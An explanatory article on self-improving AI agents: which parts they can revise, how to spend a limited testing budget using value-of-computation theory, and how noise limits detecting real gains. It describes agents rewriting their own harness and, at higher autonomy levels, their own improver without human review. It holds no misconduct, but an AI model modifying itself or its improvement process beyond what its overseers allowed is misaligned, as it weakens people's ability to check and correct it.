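# How Self-Improving AI Agents Decide What to Change and How to Spend a Limited Budget

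## What a self-improving agent can change

A self-improving AI agent is a program that does work, such as repairing software, and revises parts of itself based on the results. It combines a language model, which is a neural network that produces text, with a *harness*, which is everything around the model that shapes its work, including prompts, tools, memory and control code. The harness, which many sources call the scaffold, lets the model act over many steps, such as opening a file, running a command, reading the output and trying again. The agent may revise the harness or the model's *weights*, which are the numbers set by training. Every attempt takes money and computing time, and many attempts make the agent worse.

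### One agent, fifteen revisions

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) gives a small and fairly complete example. The agent began with simple tools for opening and closing files and running shell commands. It could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which is slow and uses many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The researchers gave it 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that a correct repair must pass, and 50 competition-style programming problems. They added two exercises of their own, one in editing files and one in finding where code defines a given name.

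After each round, the agent reviewed the records of its earlier versions, picked an improvement and wrote it into its own code. It soon had an editing tool that changed only the lines that differed. At the ninth revision, it added a tool that finds names by parsing the code. The weights of the underlying models did not change.

The score on the SWE-bench problems rose unevenly from 17% to 53%. The first revision scored 14%, the fourth 38%, the eighth 27%, the ninth 47%, the thirteenth 27%, and the fourteenth 53%. Part of this variation is noise, since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

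The whole run cost about $7,000 in model fees. Each problem took about $2 and two minutes on average, so the hundred public problems alone cost roughly $200 per version, or $3,200 for all sixteen versions. By this rough estimate, testing the versions accounted for nearly half the fees.

### The loop, step by step

A round begins when the current version attempts a set of tasks. One attempt by one version at one task is a *task run*, the natural unit for counting tests. Three attempts at each of fifty problems make 150 task runs.

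The agent next reads the evidence, meaning the scores and the logs of what it did. A single failure is a poor guide because, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, one failed run mixes accidental slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, with real defects, such as a command tool that doesn't keep track of its current folder. An agent that writes itself a new rule after every slip ends up with long and partly contradictory instructions. Shah and Kathrotia recommend grouping failures across many runs and repairing only what recurs.

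The *proposer* is the model or procedure that suggests changes. A *candidate* is a new version it proposes, and the *incumbent* is the version the candidate would replace. Robeyns and colleagues let the agent propose its own changes, while other systems use a separate and often stronger model.

Then the candidate has to attempt tasks too. The tasks whose scores determine which changes are kept form the *selection set*. In the kind of round that *RRSI* (2026) describes, the proposer also reads failures from this same set of tasks.

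Last comes the decision. In the scheme of Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, the incumbent simply stays if no candidate earns admission. Robeyns and colleagues kept every version in an archive and let the best one so far write the next. "Best" needed a definition, and theirs was a weighted sum for each problem:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

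Cost and time count only up to those limits, and an attempt that runs out of time loses half its utility. An attempt that fails instantly at no cost scores 0.5 under this formula, the same as one that succeeds just inside both limits. The choice of formula therefore has a large influence on what the agent becomes.

The *improver* is the whole procedure that proposes, tests and accepts changes, and it may itself be open to change. In the example, only part of it changes. The agent edits itself, but the rule "let the best version write the next one" stays the same in every round.

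A good score on the selection set does not establish an improvement. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which AI agents carry out research on improving other systems. In one case, a mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, trained two new versions of its own weights and compared them with the original on six tasks from SkillsBench, a collection of science, office and finance work. The original scored 0.58 and the better new version scored 0.75, so the model submitted that version. On all 37 tasks, however, the submitted version scored 0.563 and the original scored 0.567.

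The remedy is to measure the real gain on a *held-out set* of tasks, which are used only for this measurement and not to propose or select changes. The 37 tasks do not quite qualify because, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, their agents could see the evaluation tasks during development. The 50 SWE-bench problems behind the 53% do not qualify either, because their scores helped to choose which version would write the next one.

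A held-out set can also become less reliable as it is reused. Wei and colleagues note that a system called Self-Harness checks each edit against the same reserved group of tasks, so its later edits depend on decisions those tasks have already shaped. The reserved tasks have in effect become part of the selection set. Wei and colleagues also distinguish two terms that most writers use interchangeably. They use "self-evolution" for the process of revision and "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has established. By these definitions, Qwen3.8-27B showed self-evolution but not self-improvement.

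### The parts and what they cost to change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, offer a compact notation. An agent at step t is a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness, which divides into prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g. An update rule U produces the next agent:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ ; E)

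E consists of the logs, scores, critiques and suggested edits from the agent's own runs. In training, U changes θ and leaves Σ alone, and harness editing is the reverse. The rule takes the whole version history as input, so it can return to an earlier version when a change does harm. The notation omits anything the agent keeps only during a task, such as its current plan, because only lasting changes count.

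The training settings and the rest of the improver can be changed, and both belong to U rather than the agent. The training settings include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of steps.

Ren and colleagues compare training with harness changes qualitatively, without giving figures. Training takes longer and needs much more computing, but its effects are stable and spread across many tasks. Harness changes are faster, easier to reverse, and tend to suit particular situations. The table below compares individual parts. Its entries are inferred from how each part works, and nobody has measured them side by side.

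| Part | Example of a change | Cost of trying it | Undoing it | When the effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (θ) | Further training on new examples | High: data, a training run, then task runs | Reload a saved copy | After training and testing, often hours |
| Training settings | A lower learning rate | Trivial to edit, but each test needs a training run | Restore the setting and the saved weights | As for weights |
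| Prompts (p) | A reworded instruction | Low: some text, then task runs | Restore the old text | As soon as the task runs finish |
| Memory (m) | A stored lesson from a past failure | Low for each entry | Delete the entry, though later ones may build on it | When a later task calls the entry up |
| Tools (T) | A new file editor | Moderate: writing and debugging code | Restore the old code | On the next tasks that need the tool |
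| Control code (g) | A compulsory check before finishing | Moderate, with wide testing because it touches every task | Restore the old code and whatever relied on the new | After task runs of many kinds |
| Improver | A new way to diagnose failures | Highest: whole rounds of improvement | Restore the procedure; the changes it made remain | After several rounds |

Meng and colleagues had six research models each run five searches in which they could change training data, training settings and harness together, with up to $500 of services for each search. The models' average spending, excluding fees for the research models themselves, ranged from $32 to $417 a search, and their average time from three to nine hours. In another run, an agent that could change only the training data and had no internet access trained nine versions of the weights over eleven and a half hours, spent $469, and submitted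 a version that scored slightly below the starting system.

Harness edits have practical advantages besides price. Wei and colleagues observe that such edits work on a model whose owner sells access but keeps the weights private, and that a person can read the edit and compare it with the previous text. Explaining the difference between two sets of weights may take further experiments.

Even an edit that takes few resources to make may not save any at first. In a simulated office workload described in the same source, an agent wrote itself spreadsheet tools and cut its tool calls on the first task from 13 to 3, but used 15.7% more tokens and 54.9% more time. A separate series of measurements from that source showed a net saving from the second task onward. Anyone who judged the tools by the first task alone would have discarded them. The two sets of figures disagree about the first task,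 so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact amounts. Failed attempts should be counted too. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a method for measuring how well agents learn with their weights fixed, includes the resources used by proposed updates that the system rejects as malformed.

The changes in the table can also be divided into structural changes and tuning. A *structural change* alters which parts exist or how they connect, such as adding a new tool, workflow or network design. *Tuning* adjusts the settings, or hyperparameters, without changing the structure. For example, the agent built by Robeyns and colleagues has an overseer, a second model that checks every 30 seconds whether the first is stuck. Changing the interval to 60 seconds would be tuning, while removing the overseer or letting it rewrite the plan would be a structural change.

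Published results do not yet show which part of an agent is most worth changing. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists results on SWE-bench Verified by the part each system changes. One system that refines its memory went from 68.4% to 77.8%, one that makes tools as it works went from 70.6% to 75.4%, and one that trains the model went from 9.4% to 22.4%. Ranking the parts by these gains would be a mistake, because an agent that starts at 9% has far more easy failures left to fix than one that starts at 70%.

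### How the surveys draw the boundaries

Other surveys divide the system more finely. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, counts five components: the model, the harness, a system that produces training and test data, a trainer, and the improvement mechanism. *Work Agents* (2026) likewise gives separate symbols to the training environment and the optimizer's own procedure. Ren and colleagues include most of these parts in U. The finer division helps when the improver itself is being improved.

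*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* also grades systems on five levels. At the first level, people make every change. At the second, the system suggests changes that people check and apply. At the third, the system proposes, tests and applies changes on its own, but its improver is fixed. At the fourth, it can also rewrite the improver within one domain, which is how the paper defines recursive self-improvement. At the fifth, it can do this across broad and changing domains.

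In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) call an agent self-evolving if its updates depend on its own experience, last, and come at least partly from its own initiative. They apply these criteria loosely because they regard full autonomy as still an aspiration in this field.

### From proof to tests

The idea is much older than language models. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but by the account of Ren and colleagues it leaned on its user to judge the results and prune the bad ones. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to replace the human judge with mathematical proof. A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software, one that solves problems and one that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its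 utility function, which puts a value on future rewards and charges for computing time. The searcher generates pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved this statement:

utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the chance that the program, if left as it is, would keep searching and find something better later. A proof of the inequality therefore also shows that waiting is not worth it, which is why Schmidhuber can call the rewrite globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

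The Gödel machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove beneficial within its limits of time and memory. Some proofs would be easy, such as showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to make the edit. But no one has axioms for how a particular language model will respond to a new tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses an agent in another. They consider such proofs impossible in practice and use scores on coding benchmarks instead.

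An agent that tests its changes, instead of proving that they help, must answer separately three questions that a proof answered together. The first is what to change. The proof applied to one specific rewrite, but a language model can suggest far more rewrites than anyone can test.

The second is what to spend. Schmidhuber's inequality compares acting now with searching further. This is a case of *meta-reasoning*, which is reasoning about which reasoning or improvement work to do and when to stop. An agent without proofs has to estimate the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in a decision from one more piece of computation, minus the cost of that computation.

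The third is how to know that a change helped. Any evaluation has a *resolution*, the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise, and changes smaller than that pass or fail largely by luck. The best of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, an effect called the *winner's curse*. The 53% reported by Robeyns and colleagues was the highest of sixteen scores on the same fifty problems. The next version scored 51%, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 17%, but it could easily account for a few percentage points.

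## Estimating whether a change is worth trying

A language model can write a dozen candidate changes in a few minutes, but testing one version on a hundred coding problems cost Robeyns and colleagues about $200. Most candidates will never get a full test, so the agent or the person running it has to guess which ones are worth the money. Researchers have studied such guesses since the late 1960s, at first for chess programs that had to decide which moves to examine. Their theory defines exactly what a test is worth, but the numbers it requires are often hard to get.

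### The value of one more test

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper that went online much later, splits the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as which disease a patient has, and the drawbacks of the computing itself, such as the harm from delaying treatment. When delay is very harmful, a rough approximation can be worth more than a complete analysis, even to someone who regards the complete analysis as the ideal.

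The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for choosing computations one at a time. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation c as:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) ] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it will believe after seeing the result, and U(a) is the value of taking action a. The first term is the expected value of the best action after computing, and the second is the value of the action that looks best now. The agent performs the computation with the highest value. When none has a positive value, it stops computing and acts.

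As an invented example, suppose a candidate change is equally likely to raise the agent's score by 2 points or lower it by 4. Adopting it untested would lose 1 point on average, so without a test the agent would keep its current version and gain nothing. A perfect test would let the agent adopt the change only when it helps, which is half the time, for an average gain of 1 point. The test is therefore worth 1 point minus the value of the budget it uses.

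A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) applies this principle to an agent's first choice on a task, which is whether to answer, ask for clarification, request support or decline. A clarifying question doesn't help if the task requires access the agent doesn't have. For the same reason, an improver shouldn't use task runs to test a reworded prompt when the failures come from a missing tool.

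The classical theory also assumes that a computation can never do harm, apart from the resources it uses, because the agent can ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for language-model agents. One plausible reason is that text a model has already produced stays in its input and influences what it does next. Testing can also harm an improver that adopts any candidate with a higher score, because a worse candidate can score higher by luck and replace a better current version.

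### Looking more than one step ahead

The formula values each computation as if it were the last, which can make an agent give up too soon. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of adding 4 points and an 80% chance of removing 4. One batch of task runs has a 75% chance of correctly showing whether the candidate helps, and uses budget equivalent to 0.1 points. After one favorable batch, the chance that the candidate helps is 43%, still too low to adopt it. Since a single batch can't change the decision, its one-step value is −0.1 and the agent never starts testing.

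Two favorable batches would raise the chance to 69%, which is enough. An agent that runs one batch, and runs a second only if the first is favorable, gains an average of 0.25 points before subtracting an average of 0.135 for running the batches. The net gain is 0.115 points, which the one-step rule does not count.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe the full problem as a meta-level decision process. It is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, with these parts:

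- The state is the list of results so far.
- The available actions are to run another computation or to stop and act.
- Each computation costs c. Stopping pays the expected value of the action that looks best at that point.

The value of a plan is then E[−cN + maxᵢ μᵢ], where N is the number of computations the plan performs and μᵢ is the expected value of option i when the plan stops. The value of a first batch now includes the benefit of making a useful second batch possible.

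Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop computing too early but never too late. If the rule would stop now and in every state the process could still reach, stopping now is best.

They also prove that the best plan's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points, so the best plan averages at most eight batches.

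One of their cases is much like testing an agent. The incumbent has a known success rate λ, the candidate's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and each computation is a single trial that succeeds or fails. The best plan then uses at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials. Suppose a task run costs a tenth of what a solved task is worth, and the winning version will do 1,000 tasks. Dividing the cost of a run across those tasks gives c = 0.0001, so if the incumbent solves half its tasks, the limit is 2,497 runs. With only ten future tasks, the limit is 22. These limits are generous because small edits rarely change a success rate by much, but they show how strongly the right amount of testing depends on future use.

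The incumbent's value also affects which candidate to examine first. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, all with even odds, and finding out the value of either reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the incumbent is worth 0, it is better to examine the riskier option first, for an average payoff of 1.05 rather than 1.01. If the incumbent is worth 1, it is better to examine the steadier option first, for an average of 1.20 rather than 1.14. A fixed priority score for each candidate therefore can't produce both orders.

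*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) explains that looking one step ahead is optimal if each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Its counterexample is an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city as a tornado approaches. One simulation may not give her enough confidence to leave people where they are, but two or more could.

Callaway and colleagues estimated the value of a computation by weighting three quantities that are easier to calculate: the one-step value, the value of perfect information and the cost. They tuned the weights by trial. In a simple prediction problem with at most 29 computations, their method came within 5.19% of the best possible result at every cost level and beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average. However, the method relied on a correct model of the problem, which a self-improving agent rarely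 has.

### The best program for a given machine

Finding the best sequence of computations takes computation too. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed to judge whole programs instead of individual decisions. They call a program bounded-optimal if it solves:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

E is the set of situations the agent may face, and V is the average utility the program achieves in them, taking its delays into account. One example is chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. No program can find the perfect move in every position before the clock runs out. But the computer can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which one.

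For an agent that edits its own program, M is the parts it can't change, typically the computer and a language model available through a paid service. The program l includes the prompts, tools, memory, control code and improver, as well as the model's weights if the agent can retrain them. Because the improver is part of l, the resources it uses count against l. The best program may therefore use a crude rule, such as testing every candidate on 50 tasks, if a more sophisticated rule would use more resources than it saves.

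Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simple case, a machine that sorts mail by reading addresses. It can use several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the machine knows when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the most accurate network that can finish in time. If letters arrive at random, it may do better to run a fast network first and then slower ones. In their simulation, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% when six letters arrived per minute. An improver whose funding may end without notice has a similar reason to finish a cheap improvement before starting an expensive one.

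The mail sorter's learning procedure was outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian expected an agent that learns for itself to be harder to analyze. If its program is too small, it may have no stable best configuration and will have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete."

### Three changes and 1,000 task runs

Suppose an agent has 1,000 task runs to spend and three changes to consider. All the numbers are invented.

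| Change | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Task runs needed | Expected gain | Expected gain per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | 50% | 1 point | 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New tool | 30% | 4 points | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Retraining | 20% | 8 points | 800 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The best choice is the tool and retraining, which together use all 1,000 runs and have an expected gain of 2.8 points. An agent that picks changes in order of expected gain per run would miss this combination. It would try the prompt edit and the tool, for an expected 1.7 points, and have 750 runs left, which is too few for retraining. The prompt edit has the highest expected gain per run, but it uses 50 runs that retraining needs.

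The best choice can also change abruptly with the budget. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, describes a newspaper company with a few hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4 units.

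The calculation for the agent depends on several assumptions. One is that the gains add up. If the tool and retraining fix the same failures and together gain 8 points instead of 12, the expected gain falls from 2.8 to 2.56 points, but they are still the best pair.

The example also assumes that the agent detects failed changes and drops them. Suppose a failed retraining would lower the score by 2 points and the tests miss half of such failures. Retraining is then worth 0.8 points instead of 1.6, and the best pair is worth 2.0. If the tests miss every failure, retraining is worth nothing, and the prompt edit and tool become the better choice. Even the example overstates what tests can detect, because chance alone typically moves a score on 50 task runs by several points.

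The calculation also assigns no value to unspent runs. Choosing retraining over the prompt edit uses 750 more runs to gain 1.1 more points. If the agent had another change as good as the tool, with an expected gain of 1.2 points for 200 runs, it should skip retraining and try the prompt edit, the tool and the additional change.

Finally, the calculation uses only averages. If the changes succeed or fail independently, the tool and retraining have a 56% chance of producing no gain, compared with 35% for the prompt edit and the tool. Someone who needs some improvement by a deadline could reasonably choose the prompt edit and the tool, despite their lower average gain.

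We can use the same numbers to estimate the value of a preliminary test. Suppose a small pilot uses 150 runs and reveals with certainty whether retraining will work. If retraining will work, the agent uses the remaining 850 runs on retraining and the prompt edit, for an expected gain of 8.5 points. If not, it tries the prompt edit and the tool, for an expected gain of 1.7. The probability-weighted average is 3.06 points, which is 0.26 more than without the pilot. If the pilot's result is correct only 80% of the time, the average falls to 2.60, which is worse than without the pilot. The pilot is worth running only if its result is correct at least about 89% of the time.

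### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that reasoning about reasoning never ends. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states this formally. Suppose an agent would need too much computation to find the option π with the highest utility U(π). It can instead maximize U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the computation used to evaluate π. But this new function is usually harder to maximize, and C leaves out the computation needed to maximize it. If the agent adds a penalty for that computation too, it gets another function with the same problem.

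Ortega and colleagues accept that agents can use meta-reasoning, but deny that it provides a complete theory of rational choice with limited resources. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs, and the best program may contain one layer of meta-reasoning that uses little compute, or none. But someone still has to find that program, and a self-improving agent must use its own budget for the search. Practical systems end the regress by keeping some rule fixed, as Robeyns and colleagues did when they always had the best version of their agent write the next one.

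Another objection is that the calculation may be too hard to carry out. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that several basic forms of it are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Dividing time among several problems is NP-hard even when the agent knows exactly what each extra hour will achieve. So is choosing which options to evaluate before picking one, even when each evaluation takes a single step. Choosing tests to determine the state of the world is at least as hard, and in general probably harder.

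The proof for dividing time uses the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. The three-change example has the same form. Thirty possible changes give more than a billion combinations, but the problem is easy to solve when the budget is a modest whole number. A standard method fills in a table with one row per change and one column per task run in the budget, or about 30,000 entries for a budget of 1,000 runs.

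Dividing time is also easy when returns diminish steadily, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms have a setup phase that produces no improvement. Retraining is an extreme case, since in the example 799 runs achieve nothing. The table method doesn't help when early results should guide later tests. A plan that adapts to early results has to cover many possible sequences of them, so agents usually approximate.

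Meta-reasoning also uses resources that could have gone into the work. Sezener (2018) argues in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that perfect meta-reasoning will often do worse than none, because a good reasoner would have reached the same answer with less computation by skipping it. A moderate amount can do better than either extreme. He compares this with training a neural network, where many rough steps usually make more progress than a few perfectly calculated ones.

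This problem is more serious for a chess program, which has to decide quickly what to examine next, than for an improver. Testing a tool takes 200 task runs, which cost about $400 at the prices Robeyns and colleagues paid. A few model calls to decide whether the test is worthwhile cost little by comparison.

Nobody knows the probabilities, which is the hardest objection to answer. The best source is usually a record of earlier changes of the same kind, but these records are short. If 6 of 20 earlier tools helped, the estimated success rate is 30%, but a standard 95% interval runs from 12% to 54%. Earlier successes may also have been easier to achieve than new ones would be.

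Rough estimates can be good enough. In the three-change example, pairing the tool with retraining is better than pairing it with the prompt edit as long as retraining's chance of success is above 6.25%, less than a third of the assumed 20%. Pairing retraining with the tool is better than pairing it with the prompt edit as long as the tool's chance of success is above 12.5%.

Russell and Subramanian prove a related result for programs built from estimated parts. If each estimate of quality is within ε of the truth, estimation errors reduce the program's value by at most 2ε. The same reasoning applies when an agent picks one candidate from a list. If every estimate is within half a point of the truth, the chosen candidate may be half a point worse than estimated and a rejected one half a point better, so the loss is at most one point. If the agent picks a set of changes whose gains are summed,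 the possible errors must be summed as well.

### Uses in machine learning and language models

Automated machine learning, in which software searches for a suitable learning method and its settings, has used similar ideas for years. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) treats this search as meta-reasoning about how to learn. Auto-sklearn, for example, starts with methods that worked on earlier datasets. ML-Plan decides when to stop looking for new methods and re-examine the most promising ones. Other tools limit how much data they use on weak candidates, an approach related to successive halving. Hüllermeier and colleagues had the impression that existing tools did none of this in a provably optimal way, partly because the tools' designers had not framed the problem as meta-reasoning.

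Early work with language models used the value of computation as a training reward. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded each chain of reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and penalized it for length. Compared with a standard method that rewarded only correct answers, this reduced the output of Llama-3.1-8B from 215 to 146 tokens per question, with accuracy of 63.5% against 61.9%. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and are several generations old. The model also only had to learn how long to reason, which is much simpler than choosing a change to an agent.

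*MetaCtrl* (2026) addresses the same problem in newer reasoning models, which often keep reasoning after it stops helping. It adds a separate controller that decides whether more reasoning is worthwhile, without changing the reasoning model.

Deadlines make the value of reasoning harder to measure. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a language model has 2.1 to 60 seconds to decide whether to stop work on simulated laboratory samples. A late answer triggers a fallback action. The tasks are simple enough to calculate the exact expected value of each action, so the scores don't depend on luck.

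The paper compares two ways to predict the benefit of extra reasoning. One multiplies the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all valid answers. The other pairs each answer's value with that answer's own arrival time. The two predictions can differ greatly when the best answers are slow. Suppose half the answers arrive on time and are worth 1, half arrive late and would have been worth 3, and the fallback is worth nothing. The first method multiplies one half by the average value of 2 and predicts 1, but the true value is 0.5 because the fallback replaces the late answers. An improver could make the same mistake if its most valuable changes are also the ones it is least likely to finish testing.

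The value of a lasting change also depends on how long the agent will use it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a learner that can spend resources to widen the range of explanations it considers, and the benefit builds up over the remaining rounds. By the same logic, a new tool is worth more early in an agent's run than near the end. The paper contrasts its setting with work by Hammar and colleagues on repeatedly refining an answer, where the best stopping threshold doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

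It also cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared token budget among problems, they respond only weakly to how many points each problem is worth. If that also holds for improvers, calculating the budget in ordinary code would be safer than leaving it to the model's judgment.

The most direct test on agents comes from Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*. They built an agent in which a controller directs workers that carry out the task. In each cycle, the controller updates its account of progress, proposes possible next steps, judges which one is worth its cost, and assigns the work. It doesn't see the remaining budget while proposing steps, so that it won't rule out an expensive idea too early. Every call the controller makes comes out of the same budget as the workers' calls:

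remaining budget next cycle = remaining budget now − controller calls − worker calls

Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that had the same workers and the same total number of calls but chose each action in a single step. They used three models and four benchmarks, with 100 calls per problem on the reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench, which tests whether an agent can reconstruct a program. The agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points on the three reasoning benchmarks. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, it scored 71.5%, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

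The controller kept improving as the number of calls grew, while the simpler agent leveled off. With small budgets, however, the controller's overhead could make the results worse. This is consistent with Sezener's argument that meta-reasoning is worthwhile only when its benefit outweighs the resources it uses.

The experiment doesn't show that estimating the value of each step caused the gains, because the controller also kept compact notes and used its memory differently, and Dahal and colleagues did not test these features separately. The two agents may also have cost different amounts, since calls vary in length. The controller judged value by following written instructions, without calculating probabilities, and it chose the next step in a task, not a lasting change to the agent. A closer test for an improver would be to record the predicted gain of every proposed change and later compare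 it with the gain on held-out tasks.

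## Finding how small an improvement the tests can detect

Comparing predicted gains with measured ones is useful only if the tests can detect gains of that size. Suppose an incumbent solves half its tasks, a candidate is truly 2 points better, and each version attempts 100 tasks once. Chance typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 7 points, so the better candidate scores higher than the incumbent only about 61% of the time. A candidate that is truly 2 points worse scores higher about 39% of the time. If the proposer writes equal numbers of better and worse candidates like these, an improver that keeps whichever version scores higher will adopt about two harmful changes for every three helpful ones.

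It therefore makes sense to measure how small an improvement the tests can detect before choosing what to change. For the 1-point prompt edit in the earlier example, even with 50 task runs of each version, the two scores would typically differ by 10 points by chance. Someone who knows this beforehand can look for larger changes or spend part of the budget on better tests.

One way to find the smallest improvement the tests can detect is to test a version against itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test together with positive controls, which are comparisons with a known difference. For an agent, this could mean testing the incumbent twice, treating the second copy as a candidate, and then disabling a useful tool to check that the score falls. If the incumbent's two scores often differ by 5 points, a candidate's 5-point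 lead is weak evidence of improvement.

### Two kinds of variation

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, divide the variation in an agent's scores into two parts:

Var(score) = σ² + τ²

Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of the scores when one fixed version takes the same test repeatedly. The scores vary because of randomness in the model's output and in the environment. An improvement run is one complete use of a method, from the starting agent to the final version. Tau (τ) is the standard deviation in true quality among the final versions from independent improvement runs of the same method. These versions differ because the proposer writes different candidates in each run and because early luck affects which candidates it builds on.

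Only σ limits how small a difference the tests can detect between two particular versions, since both versions are fixed. When the comparison is between two improvement methods, τ also limits it, since each run of a method ends with a new version.

To estimate the two, a researcher can run a method several times and test each final version M times. The average variance among tests of the same version estimates σ². The variance among the versions' mean scores is slightly too large to serve as τ², because each mean still contains some noise, so the estimate is:

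τ² ≈ variance of the mean scores − σ²/M

σ and τ can be very different. Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites harness code, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. They found a σ of 2.2 points and a τ of 12.3 points. Testing one of the final versions a hundred times would show how good that version is, but little about what the next improvement run would produce.

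Estimating σ by retesting on the same tasks captures only what Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question. It leaves out data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the starting agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 72.4% on 53 test tasks, with a σ of 3.0 points. If each test had used 53 new tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about √(0.724 × 0.276 / 53), or 6.1 points. Predictions about performance on future tasks need to allow for this larger figure.

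Self-improvement can itself add variation. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents three times each, with and without two methods that store lessons in memory. Variation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with one of the methods. An agent that draws a bad lesson from an unlucky early task carries it into later ones. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. The agents also learned during the test, so the results mix σ and τ.

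### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher runs each of two improvement methods N times and tests every final version once. Each method's average score then has variance (τ² + σ²)/N, and the difference between the averages has twice that variance. By convention, the researcher declares a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which keeps false alarms to 5%. To find a true difference 80% of the time, a probability known as the test's power, that difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For a true difference Δ, this gives:

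N ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

With a total standard deviation of 4.1 points and a true difference of 3.4 points, N is 2 × 7.85 × 16.8 / 11.6, or about 23 runs of each method. Both inputs are realistic. Zeng and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench, and 3.4 points is the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor in 171 results they collected from nine papers. None of those results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one improvement run.

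The formula also gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect. With the same standard deviation, that difference is about 16 points with one run per method, about 9 with three, and about 5 with ten. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. When there are very few runs, the formula somewhat underestimates how many are needed, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same small sample.

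When comparing a candidate with an incumbent, N is the number of times each version is run on the whole test, and τ is no longer needed. If σ is 4 points, detecting a 3.4-point gain requires 22 runs of the whole test per version. With 53 tasks in the test, that is 1,166 task runs per version, or roughly $4,700 for both versions at the $2 per task run that Robeyns and colleagues paid.

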